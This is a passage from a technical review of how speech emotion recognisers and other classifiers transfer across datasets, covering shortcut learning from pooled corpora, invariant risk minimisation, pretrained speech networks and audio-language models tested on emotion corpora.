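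No score was reliable in every case. One based on the nuclear norm of the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy for models from one adaptation method. For models from another method on the same pair of datasets, the correlation was −0.42, so the score tended to rank worse models higher. Scores were even less useful for choosing between methods. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, the correlation between source error and target accuracy was 0.57 within a single method, but −0.04 when the researchers pooled the best-scoring models from all methods.

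Adaptation can still be worthwhile under these conditions. Xiong and colleagues report results on the same pair for eight of the scores. With five of them, the model chosen from all the adaptation methods did better than an unadapted model chosen with the same score. With the other three, it did worse.

Part of the gap to the best model is luck. The brain-scan test sets have only about 100 people each, so the highest of more than a thousand results will usually overstate how good the model behind it is. Luck should matter much less for the chest X-rays, which number in the thousands, yet the gap in one of those transfers was still 10.6 points.

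Combining models avoids relying on one score to choose between them. On a wildlife dataset in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), the model with the highest source accuracy was 9.8 points worse than the best model, while the one that agreed most with all the models' combined predictions was within 0.9 points of the best. Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of models chosen by all 13 scores and reached 78.0%, almost the same as using the best score for each pair of datasets. But combining fails if too many of the models are bad. On one pair of X-ray datasets, the combined model scored 55.1%, barely above chance, whereas labelling 1% of the target's validation images and choosing the model that did best on them gave 77.1%.

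## Does training on several datasets at once help?

Training on several datasets together, or pooling them, often helps when the pool includes labelled data from the target dataset. Without such data, the results for emotional speech are much weaker. In one experiment, models trained on three corpora together did no better on a fourth than models trained on a single corpus did on average. Pooling can weaken a shortcut that holds in only one corpus, but it can also create a new one, because the corpus a clip comes from may help predict its label.

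### How pooling removes shortcuts and creates them

In the earlier example, an electrical hum indicates the right emotion in 95% of clips in one corpus, while a vocal cue is right in 80% of clips everywhere. If a developer adds a second corpus of the same size, the vocal cue becomes more accurate than the hum across the pool only if the hum is right in less than 65% of the new clips. If the hum is right in 50% of them, its average falls to about 73%, below the vocal cue's 80%. But if it is right in 75%, its average is 85%, and training still favours it.

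*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a similar example with pictures of cows. If 80% of the cows in one dataset and 90% in another stand on green pasture, a network trained on both can still rely on the grass.

Sometimes a cue is linked to opposite labels in two corpora, for example when a hum accompanies angry clips in one and calm clips in the other. These relations cancel out only if the network can't tell the corpora apart. Otherwise, it may learn to associate the hum with anger in the first corpus and calm in the second. This is a realistic risk, because simple classifiers can tell almost perfectly which corpus a speech clip comes from.

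Differences in class proportions can create a shortcut even without a hum. Suppose 90% of clips in corpus A and 10% in corpus B are angry, and the corpora are equally large. When the vocal cue suggests that a clip from A is calm, the probability of anger is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

The most accurate rule is therefore to label every clip from A angry and every clip from B calm, regardless of the voice. Its unweighted average recall (UAR) is 90% over the whole pool but 50%, or chance, within each corpus. Developers can detect this by scoring each corpus separately. They can also weight the classes equally within each corpus, so that the corpus no longer predicts the label.

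Pooling datasets doesn't resolve differences in labelling either. If one dataset labels recordings with the intended emotion and another with the emotion listeners heard, the network must compromise between the two or learn which rule goes with which dataset. In both cases, it still can't determine which rule a third dataset will follow.

### Pools with and without the target

Many published scores for pooled training come from tests on the same corpora used for training. For example, *EmoNet* (2026) describes a small network trained and tested on a pool of RAVDESS, SAVEE and TESS, a Canadian corpus with two speakers. This test does not show how well the network would do on a fourth corpus. TESS also supplies 2,800 of the 4,720 clips, so if the test set has the same proportions, almost 60% of the clips used to calculate overall accuracy come from two women.

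Milner and colleagues tested both kinds of pool with their four English corpora. The table gives weighted accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%. The first three rows are for networks trained on a single corpus.

| Training data | eNTERFACE | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 92.0 | 75.0 | 64.1 | 52.8 |
| One other corpus, average of three | 55.6 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 49.1 |
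| One other corpus, best of three | 61.2 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| All four corpora | 81.6 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 55.0 |
| All four, with domain-adversarial training | 79.6 | 76.8 | 64.9 | 55.6 |
| The three other corpora | 56.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 48.1 |
| The three others, then adapted to the target | 84.8 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 55.5 |

Milner and colleagues trained networks on three corpora and tested them on the fourth. These networks did worse than networks trained on the best single source corpus in every test except the one on IEMOCAP. The paper nevertheless concludes that several mismatched corpora are more useful than one. It also says that the three-corpus networks beat those trained on the worst single source, but this is true only on eNTERFACE and IEMOCAP. The two tie at 52.0% on RAVDESS, and the worst single source is slightly better on MOSEI.

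The best single source is a demanding baseline, because a developer without target labels wouldn't know which source to choose. But the three-corpus networks average 53.5% over the four tests, almost the same as the single-source networks. Small differences in the table mean little, since the eNTERFACE and RAVDESS test sets contain only 150 and 240 clips, from five speakers each.

One reason for the poor results may be that MOSEI dominates the pool. When RAVDESS is the target, MOSEI supplies about two thirds of the training clips, and the pooled network got the same score as a network trained on MOSEI alone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MOSEI was the best single source for eNTERFACE, and adding two more corpora to it lowered the score from 61.2% to 56.0%.

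Including the target corpus in training raised the average much more, to 69.0%. Most of this gain comes from the target data itself, since training on the target alone averaged 71.0%. Adding the other three corpora to the target helped on MOSEI, made almost no difference on RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, and lowered the score on eNTERFACE by 10 points. That drop may partly reflect eNTERFACE's script, because sentences that give away the label are a less useful cue when only a tenth of the training clips come from eNTERFACE.

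Adding domain-adversarial training changed the average by only 0.3 points. Milner and colleagues gave the adversarial part a weight of 0.007, so it probably removed little information about the corpus. They also used labelled clips from all four corpora, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help on an unfamiliar corpus.

Training on the three other corpora and then adapting to the target gave the best result on IEMOCAP, 3 points above training on IEMOCAP alone. It also gained almost 3 points on MOSEI, but on the two acted corpora it did worse than training on the target alone. Other corpora therefore seem to help most when the target is hard to learn from its own data.

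In recent work, Fournier and colleagues report that models trained on young and older adults together did not generalise better than models trained on one age group.

### Merging the data or combining separate models

Developers can train a separate model on each corpus instead of merging the corpora, then combine the models' predictions by vote. Each model sees only one corpus, so it cannot learn that one corpus contains more anger than another. It can still learn the shortcuts of its own corpus, but voting helps if the models make different mistakes.

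*Using multiple databases for training in emotion recognition* (Schuller, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) compared merging and voting on six corpora of natural or elicited emotion, using three kinds of classifier. For arousal, merging the data improved accuracy by 9.0% over training on a single other corpus, and voting improved it by 4.8%. These are relative gains, so a score of 60% would rise to about 65% with merging and 63% with voting. For valence, voting did best.

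These results favour pooling more than those of Milner and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Schuller and colleagues predicted broad classes of arousal and valence, while Milner and colleagues distinguished six emotions. Arousal may transfer more easily because loudness and pitch tend to rise with it in most corpora.

A third approach shares most of a network between corpora but gives each corpus some parameters of its own. *EmoNet* (Gerczuk, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2021), a different system from the 2026 EmoNet, combines 84,181 recordings from 26 speech emotion corpora, over 65 hours in total. Its shared layers can learn from all 26 corpora, while small modules added for each corpus, called residual adapters, allow for differences in recording and labelling.

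This design suits a developer who has labelled data from every corpus of interest. A new corpus has no adapter, so the developer must train one or choose an existing one. As Fournier and colleagues point out, the collection includes only corpora with emotion categories, so the results don't show whether the approach works for numerical ratings.

*Interaffection of Multiple Datasets with Neural Networks in Speech Emotion Recognition* compares a single shared model with a multi-task model that treats the datasets as related but separate tasks. The paper concludes that more data does not always produce a more general model of emotional speech.

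### Is a larger corpus better than a different one?

The Thai corpus THAI-SER helps separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its source. It contains 27,854 utterances by 200 actors, from both scripted and improvised scenes. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* compares it with IEMOCAP as a training source, first at full size and then with both cut to similar hours and the same number of speakers. The table shows UAR in per cent on two acted corpora, EMO-DB (German) and EMOVO (Italian). The four corpora share only four classes (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech), so chance is 25%.

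| Training corpus | Hours of speech | EMO-DB | EMOVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, reduced | 2.5 | 35.8 | 33.6 |
| IEMOCAP, full | 5.6 | 36.6 | 33.8 |
| THAI-SER, reduced | 2.5 | 50.4 | 42.4 |
| THAI-SER, full | 7.7 | 52.0 | 43.1 |

Replacing the reduced IEMOCAP with an equal amount of THAI-SER raised scores by 15 points on EMO-DB and 9 on EMOVO. Tripling the amount of THAI-SER, which also brought in many more actors, added less than 2 points on either. A developer adding to a training pool might therefore gain more from a different kind of corpus than from more data of the same kind.

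It's unclear what makes THAI-SER the better source. Its makers trained only on clips whose labels had at least 71% agreement, which removed many ambiguous examples. They also had actors speak the same scripted sentences in every emotion, so a model can't infer the emotion from the words.

THAI-SER's makers argue that its scripted scenes are more consistent than IEMOCAP's, because adding them to the improvised ones helped on other corpora, while adding IEMOCAP's often did not. Results with the reduced corpora don't support this, since adding scripted scenes raised unweighted average recall (UAR) on all three test corpora for IEMOCAP and on two of three for THAI-SER.

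Variety within a corpus also doesn't protect against every new condition. The studio recordings in THAI-SER cover 160 actors and two rooms, one soundproofed and one not. A network trained on these recordings had an unweighted average recall of 62.6% on new speakers in the studios but 53.9% on the Zoom recordings.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Some of the clearest evidence that an extra dataset can make a model worse comes from medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four chest X-ray datasets, treating each as a hospital. They trained networks on data from one hospital, then added data from a second and tested on both. They made 108 comparisons, covering 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia.

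Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images, ill and healthy patients from each of the two hospitals. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When the total number of training images stayed the same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

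Compton and colleagues attribute this to differences between hospitals in how common each disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of images from one hospital and 1.3% from another. When the two datasets are combined, knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia, but it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are ill. A network that uses this shortcut should become more accurate on ill patients from the first hospital and healthy patients from the second, and less accurate on healthy patients from the first and ill patients from the second. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

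Networks can also very easily identify which hospital an image came from. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image picked the correct one of four hospitals 73% of the time. Even networks trained only to detect disease had features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

Adding a hospital with few ill patients also makes the disease rarer in the training data, which may be a simpler cause of part of the harm. A network may then classify fewer patients as ill at every hospital, even if it doesn't recognise which hospital they came from. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to this, and it was already low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. The harm tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate, which fits both explanations. If rarity is the cause,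 lowering the probability threshold for classifying a patient as ill would recover some of the loss.

Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the hospitals' disease rates by removing healthy patients from the one with the lower rate. This gave better results than unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, but in 14 of the 47, training on one hospital was still better. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discards data. They did not test reweighting, which would balance the hospitals without removing images.

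### Looking for cues that work the same way in every corpus

Ordinary pooling ignores which corpus each example came from. Invariant risk minimisation, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses that information to search for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training corpus. Domain-adversarial training is instead designed to make the features themselves equally common in every corpus.

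Let Φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the classifier that uses them, and R_e the error on training corpus e. The method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ over all } w', \text{ for every } e$$

The condition means that no corpus would do better with a classifier of its own. This is hard to solve directly, so in practice Φ produces the prediction itself, and a penalty replaces the condition:

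$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \beta \,\Big( \tfrac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big]$$

The number w multiplies the network's output, and β sets the penalty's strength. If making the predictions more or less confident would reduce the error on one of the datasets, the slope of that dataset's error at w = 1 isn't zero, and the penalty adds to the training loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

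A network that uses only colour does best on the pool when it assigns its answers a probability of 85%. This is too high for the first training set and too low for the second, so the network is penalised. A network that uses only shape can assign 75% in both sets without a penalty. With the usual logarithmic loss, the total loss over the two training sets is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, while the penalty for colour is only 0.015 before it is multiplied by β. The objective is therefore lower for shape than for this colour network only when β exceeds about 19.

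In the experiment, ordinary pooled training classified 87.4% of training images correctly but only 17.1% of test images. Invariant risk minimisation classified 70.8% of training images and 66.9% of test images correctly. A network trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% on the test set.

The method can only remove a shortcut whose reliability differs between the training datasets. If the hum predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in all of them, the method doesn't penalize the model for using it.

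Another problem is that class proportions differ between emotion corpora. Suppose the vocal cue is right for 80% of clips in each class. When the cue indicates anger, the probability of anger is 80% in a corpus where half the clips are angry, but 31% in a corpus where only one in ten clips is angry. The method would penalise a useful cue because anger is rarer in one corpus. Balancing the classes within each corpus first would avoid this.

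### How many corpora does the method need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines when the method finds the features that relate to the label in the same way in every corpus. The analysis assumes that other features vary between corpora, while class proportions stay the same. If the observed data are a linear mixture of both kinds of features and the network's features are also linear, the method succeeds only when there are more training corpora than varying features. With 20 independent varying cues from rooms, microphones and scripts, it would need at least 21 corpora.

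With too few training corpora, the network can combine features whose relation to the label varies between corpora into one whose relation is the same in all of them. A network that uses this combination meets the method's condition and has a lower training error than the intended solution, so the method selects it. The coloured digits have two training sets and only one varying feature, colour, which may be why two sets were enough.

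Another difficulty is that a non-linear network can have a low penalty on the training corpora and still fail on a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that ignores the varying features on almost all the training data but uses them on inputs unlike any in training. Its penalty is almost zero, yet on a sufficiently different corpus it gives nearly the same answers as a network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data. If the varying features' relationship to the label is reversed there, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not how often training would find it.

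### Has anything beaten plain pooling?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain pooled training with eight alternatives on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image collections. Each collection contains several datasets for the same task, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each network trained on all but one of the datasets in a collection and was tested on the one left out. The study required 45,900 networks because it tried 20 settings for each method and repeated everything three times.

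The table shows average accuracy in per cent for plain pooling and four of the alternatives, with three ways of choosing the settings.

| Method | Chosen on held-out data from the training datasets | Chosen by leaving out one training dataset at a time | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
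| Correlation alignment | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat plain pooling by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Plain pooling also beat the best earlier published results on all four collections where they compared the two. On a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The researchers suspect that a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning explain these results. Earlier papers may have credited new methods with gains that a better version of plain pooling would also have achieved.

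Results on the coloured digits depend on how the researchers chose the settings. When they used target labels to choose, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and plain pooling 58.5%, averaged over the three versions of the test. When they used held-out data from the training sets, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%, because colour helps predict the labels in those sets and choosing this way favours networks that rely on it.

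*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason why the alternatives do no better. These methods add a penalty to the training error and minimise the sum, which can leave the network with more training error than necessary and worsen its performance on both familiar and new data. The paper proposes minimising the penalty only among networks that already fit the training data as well as possible, and reports results that support this explanation.

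In DomainBed, the alternatives to plain pooling didn't work better, but that doesn't mean plain pooling works well. On photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations, models trained with plain pooling were right 47.2% of the time. DomainBed also didn't include networks trained on a single dataset, so its results can't show how much pooling itself helps.

These results are from 2020, so they don't show how newer methods compare. DALN's gains in Kaloga and Kodrasi's 2026 speech experiments don't contradict the 2020 results, because DALN trained on unlabelled target recordings and the DomainBed methods had no unlabelled target data.

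## Do pretrained models and a little target data work better?

Pretrained models and a little target data often work better. Recognisers built on pretrained speech networks can lose less accuracy on a new corpus than older recognisers do, and training on labelled target speech can recover much of the remaining loss. In one experiment, a recogniser trained on English and then on 10 hours of Mandarin predicted arousal about as well as one trained on 102 hours of Mandarin, though the two corpora followed the same labelling protocol. In other experiments, further training on a different corpus made a model worse.

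### How a network learns from unlabelled speech

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled recordings by hiding part of each one and making the network predict what is missing. *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compared two such networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which have the same design. Seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of transformer layers then turns these lists into features by combining information from the whole recording. The large version of each network has 24 transformer layers and 317 million parameters.

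HuBERT learns to predict which group of similar sounds each hidden moment belongs to. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the hidden sound out of a set of candidates. If c is the network's output for the hidden moment, q the true sound and q′ any of the candidates, its main loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s(c,q)/\kappa}}{\sum_{q'} e^{\,s(c,q')/\kappa}}$$

where s measures similarity and κ is a constant. The wrong candidates come from other moments of the same recording. A steady hum is present in all of them, so it doesn't help the network find the right one. This gives the network less reason to represent the hum. Pretraining also covers thousands of hours of speech and uses no emotion labels, so it can't link a hum to anger.

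Training on emotion labels after pretraining can still teach a classifier to rely on sounds that happen to accompany an emotion in the source dataset. Pretrained features keep a lot of information unrelated to emotion, such as who is speaking. If a hum accompanies anger in the source recordings and the features contain any trace of it, the classifier can learn to use the hum to predict anger.

### Why valence gained most

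Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on MSP-Podcast, which means that they continued training most of the network's own parameters on the emotion ratings. They then tested the networks on MSP-Podcast and, without further training, on IEMOCAP. These are the concordance correlation coefficients (CCC) of the best network, a large wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on audiobooks, telephone calls and other English speech:

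| | MSP-Podcast | IEMOCAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.745 | 0.663 | 11% |
| Dominance | 0.634 | 0.518 | 18% |
| Valence | 0.635 | 0.448 | 29% |

A convolutional network without pretraining lost 34% for arousal and 52% for dominance. Part of each drop may come from IEMOCAP being harder, but that applies to both networks, so comparing them is still informative.

On MSP-Podcast itself, the pretrained network was no better at arousal or dominance than the best earlier system. For valence, its CCC was about 0.26 higher than the 0.377 of an earlier system that used only audio. It seems to have improved because it had learned to use the words. Arousal is easy to hear in the voice, but whether someone is pleased or upset is often clearer from what they say.

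*Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) tested this by transcribing the MSP-Podcast clips automatically and having a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, so any remaining emotion was in the words. The fine-tuned network still had a CCC of 0.386 for valence, but only 0.041 for arousal and 0.048 for dominance. About one in three transcribed words was wrong, so the words probably contribute more than the valence figure suggests.

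When the researchers kept the transformer layers fixed and trained only a final layer, the CCC for valence on the synthetic speech was 0.015. The fine-tuned network had therefore learned the link between words and valence from the podcast labels, and it could have learned links that hold only in that corpus. One such link may be between negation and low valence. MSP-Podcast clips with more negations tend to have slightly lower valence ratings, and the fine-tuned network gave neutral phrases such as "that was a commercial flight" lower valence when the researchers negated them. It also gave negative phrases lower valence when they were negated, which should have made them more positive, but that difference was not statistically significant.

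The amount of training data needed also suggests that what the network learns from words depends on the corpus. Wagner and colleagues found that valence scores on MSP-Podcast kept improving until they had used about three quarters of its training clips. When tested on IEMOCAP, a network trained on 7.5% of those clips scored less than 0.05 below one trained on all of them. They suggest that IEMOCAP's vocabulary differs too much from the podcasts' for the extra words to help.

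### Does better transfer come from pretraining?

Wagner and colleagues attribute the better transfer mainly to the transformer design. They trained the same large network without pretraining and plotted its features for clips from both corpora in two dimensions. The features did not separate by corpus or speaker, whereas those from the convolutional network did. Pretraining improved predictions of arousal and dominance only slightly but was essential for predicting valence.

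The plots are weak evidence that the features contain no information about the corpus, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier would find. Wagner and colleagues note that the network's accuracy varied strongly between speakers, even though the plots show no speaker clusters. Training a classifier to identify the corpus from the features would be a better test.

More pretraining data did not reliably help either. A network pretrained on more than 400,000 hours of speech in many languages had a valence CCC of 0.359 on MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.636 for a much smaller HuBERT pretrained on English audiobooks. The multilingual network improved more when the researchers added features from a text model, so it had probably learned less from the English words.

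The kind of pretraining can make little difference on the source corpus but a large difference on a new one, so held-out scores on the source may not show which network will transfer better. Phukan and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen features of eight networks, including UniSpeech-SAT, a self-supervised speech network, and x-vector, a network trained to recognise speakers. On CREMA-D, accuracy was 69% with UniSpeech-SAT and 68% with x-vector. When the classifiers trained on CREMA-D were tested on EMO-DB, accuracy was 32% with UniSpeech-SAT and 64% with x-vector.

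### From English to Mandarin with a few hours of labels

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) ran the most direct test of how much target data a pretrained recogniser needs, reported in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* They started with WavLM Large, a 316-million-parameter network pretrained on 94,000 hours of mostly English speech. They fine-tuned it on 104 hours of MSP-Podcast, then on 1 to 20 hours of BIIC-Podcast, the Taiwanese Mandarin corpus that Upadhyay and colleagues used as a target in their fairness tests. For comparison, they fine-tuned WavLM directly on the same amounts of Mandarin and on all 102 hours of it. They averaged five training runs for each condition.

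The table compares the network trained on all the Mandarin speech with the adapted network that did best on the development set, a separate set of labelled Mandarin clips:

| | 102 hours of Mandarin only | English, then some Mandarin | Mandarin used in adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, CCC | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 hours |
| Arousal, correlation | 0.606 | 0.624 | 10 hours |
| Valence, CCC | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 hours |
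| Valence, correlation | 0.365 | 0.362 | 20 hours |
| Dominance, CCC | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 hours |
| Dominance, correlation | 0.130 | 0.183 | 10 hours |

For arousal, the English data replaced about nine tenths of the labelled Mandarin. With only 1 or 2 hours of Mandarin, starting from the English recogniser worked significantly better than starting from WavLM for all three ratings.

The valence result is less impressive than it looks, because the network trained on 102 hours of Mandarin also predicts valence poorly. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that WavLM's mostly English pretraining is responsible, which would fit the evidence that valence depends on words. The dominance scores are hard to interpret because the network trained only on Mandarin had a CCC of 0.307 on the development set but 0.087 on the test set. The only explanation the researchers offer is possible errors in the labels.

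Results were also less favourable on the development set. The adapted networks needed only one hour of Mandarin to match the full Mandarin network on arousal, but most of their scores for valence and dominance stayed significantly lower even with 20 hours.

Adaptation looks easier in this experiment than it would be for most developers, partly because the two corpora are similar. Both contain natural speech from online recordings, and their makers used the same seven-point scales and annotation protocol. This removes much of the difference in labelling, which developers cannot detect from unlabelled data. Even before adaptation, the English recogniser's development scores were only about 0.05 to 0.1 below the Mandarin recogniser's on most measures. Developers working with an acted corpus labelled with intended emotions would probably need more target data.

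The other is that the researchers used the development set, which contains 22 hours of labelled Mandarin, to decide when to stop training. Even the "1 hour" condition therefore depended on far more than one hour of labelled speech. A developer with only one hour would have to set part of it aside to do this or guess when to stop.

### Asking a language model to name the emotion

Developers can avoid training on emotion corpora by using a language model that accepts audio. They give the model a clip and a list of emotions, and it generates a text answer. Zhang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. Used this way, both did worse than supervised systems.

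Their scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2-Audio, macro-F1 differed by more than 20 points between the best and worst of five prompts on 11 of the 35 corpora, and by 49 points on TESS. Asking it to transcribe the speech before naming the emotion lowered its score on 22 of 28 acted corpora but raised it on 6 of 7 natural ones. This makes sense because many acted corpora use the same sentences for every emotion, so the transcript doesn't help identify the emotion. The models scored lower than supervised systems even with the best prompt for each corpus, which a developer could not identify without target labels.

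In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined how such models handle a conflict between voice and words. They used a speech synthesiser to combine emotional voices from CREMA-D with new sentences, then asked four models to identify both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. The models got both right for 51% to 88% of clips when an angry voice spoke negative words, and for 0% to 44% when it spoke positive words.

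Some of the voices were unclear. In a sample of 150 clips, the majority choice of three listeners matched the intended emotion for only 65%. But unclear voices alone would not explain such a large difference between positive and negative words. A model that relies this much on words may do well on natural conversation but fail on an acted corpus, or on a furious caller who uses polite words.

The effect looks smaller in real recordings. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on MELD and MOSEI. For GPT-audio, each one-unit increase in measured conflict between cues raised the odds of an error by a factor of 1.15 on MELD and 1.20 on MOSEI. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the factors were 1.14 and 0.96, both consistent with no effect. Its tests used a smaller sample and could easily have missed an effect as small as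 GPT-audio's.

Stronger models may need less help from emotion corpora. *EmoS* (2026) tests ten skills of emotional intelligence in spoken language, including recognising, understanding and managing emotions. Qwen2-Audio scored 27.2%, close to the 26.4% expected from guessing, while Qwen3-Omni scored 50.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6% and GPT-4o-Audio 54.1%. People scored 84.8%. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore probably understate what newer models can do, although a test of emotional intelligence does not measure transfer between corpora. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding a language model's answers to a supervised recogniser's predictions.

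### When the test corpus was in the training data

A cross-corpus test assumes that the target corpus is new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the model was trained on a large share of the available audio. According to Zhang and colleagues, the published training data of Audio Flamingo 3 include IEMOCAP and MELD. Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed the 370,000 hours of audio they trained it on, so outsiders cannot tell which corpora were included.

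How this affects a test depends on what the model's training data included. If it included unlabelled target recordings, the test resembles unsupervised domain adaptation. If it included labelled clips from the same corpus, the test is a within-corpus test, even when the test clips are new. If it included the test clips with their labels, the model may have memorised some answers. All three can be called "zero-shot", which usually means only that the developer did no further training for the task.

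The effect of prior exposure on the scores is hard to measure. With the best prompt for each corpus, Qwen2-Audio beat Audio Flamingo 3 on 26 of the 35 corpora. The other nine include both IEMOCAP and MELD, which would happen about 6% of the time if the nine were picked at random. Prior exposure could explain this pattern, but so could Audio Flamingo 3's mainly English training data.

Researchers can at least remove known overlaps. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on CREMA-D, MELD and their own synthetic clips. They tested the models on a collection drawn from several emotion corpora, after removing the clips from CREMA-D and MELD. This prevents overlap with the fine-tuning data, but not with the models' earlier training data. Recordings made after a model's release would be a safer test.

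### Fine-tuning an audio-language model

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models with LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a small correction to some of them. If W is a fixed square matrix in the network with d rows, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W + 2BA$$

where B has d rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and d columns. With d = 4,000, W has 16 million entries, but B and A together have only 64,000. In total, they trained less than 0.15% of the parameters, all of them in the language part of the model.

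Qwen2-Audio averaged a macro-F1 of 66.0% on acted corpora and 40.1% on natural ones when it was fine-tuned and tested on the same corpus. The average gain over the best prompt was 23.7 points. But a small amount of target data was not enough to catch up with conventional methods. The fine-tuned model beat the supervised reference on none of the nine corpora with fewer than 1,000 clips. On EMOVO, for example, it scored 30%, while a small classifier on frozen speech features scored 56%. It beat the reference on 7 of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 clips.

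They then fine-tuned on one of four English corpora and tested on the others. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent. The figures for "Another corpus" are averages over the three possible training corpora.

| Model and fine-tuning data | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, none | 69.4 | 59.4 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, another corpus | 80.7 | 76.5 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
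| Qwen2-Audio, the target | 91.1 | 82.4 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, none | 59.8 | 64.0 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, another corpus | 54.5 | 57.5 | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, the target | 75.2 | 65.2 | 25.7 | 19.1 |

For Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuning on another corpus helped in 11 of 12 cases. The average score was 6 points lower than with fine-tuning on the target, compared with a loss of roughly 30 points in the experiments of Phukan and colleagues. Some of this success may reflect corpora already in the model's training data. The average also includes MSP-Podcast, where even fine-tuning on the target worked poorly. Scores fell only when the model was fine-tuned on IEMOCAP and tested on MELD. The prompt can list emotions that the source lacks, but fine-tuning on IEMOCAP gave the model no examples of three of MELD's seven emotions: disgust, fear and surprise.

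Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on one corpus made it perform worse on another in 9 of 12 cases. The three largest drops, of 11 to 23 points, were on the three other corpora after fine-tuning on MSP-Podcast, the largest natural corpus available.

### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Ananya Kumar and colleagues described one way this can happen in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Suppose arousal equals loudness plus pitch, both measured relative to their averages, and that a pretrained network already has a single feature that adds the two:

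$$\text{prediction} = v\,(a \times \text{loudness} + b \times \text{pitch}), \qquad a = b = 1$$

The final weight v is new and starts at 0. Only loudness varies in the source corpus, and only pitch varies in the target corpus. If developers train only v, it rises to 1, and the predictions are right on both corpora.

If they train all three numbers together in small steps, v and a rise until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and a = 1.27. Pitch never varies in the source, so b stays the same. The predictions are perfect on the source but 21% too small on the target. With a worse starting value, v = 2, the target predictions would end up 82% too large, although the source predictions are equally good in every case.

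The example also suggests a remedy, training the final layer first and the rest of the network afterwards. Once v reaches 1, the source error is zero, so further training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested ten shifts between image datasets and found that, on data like the source, full fine-tuning averaged 2 points higher than training only the final layer, but on the shifted data it averaged 7 points lower. Training in two stages did better than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data.

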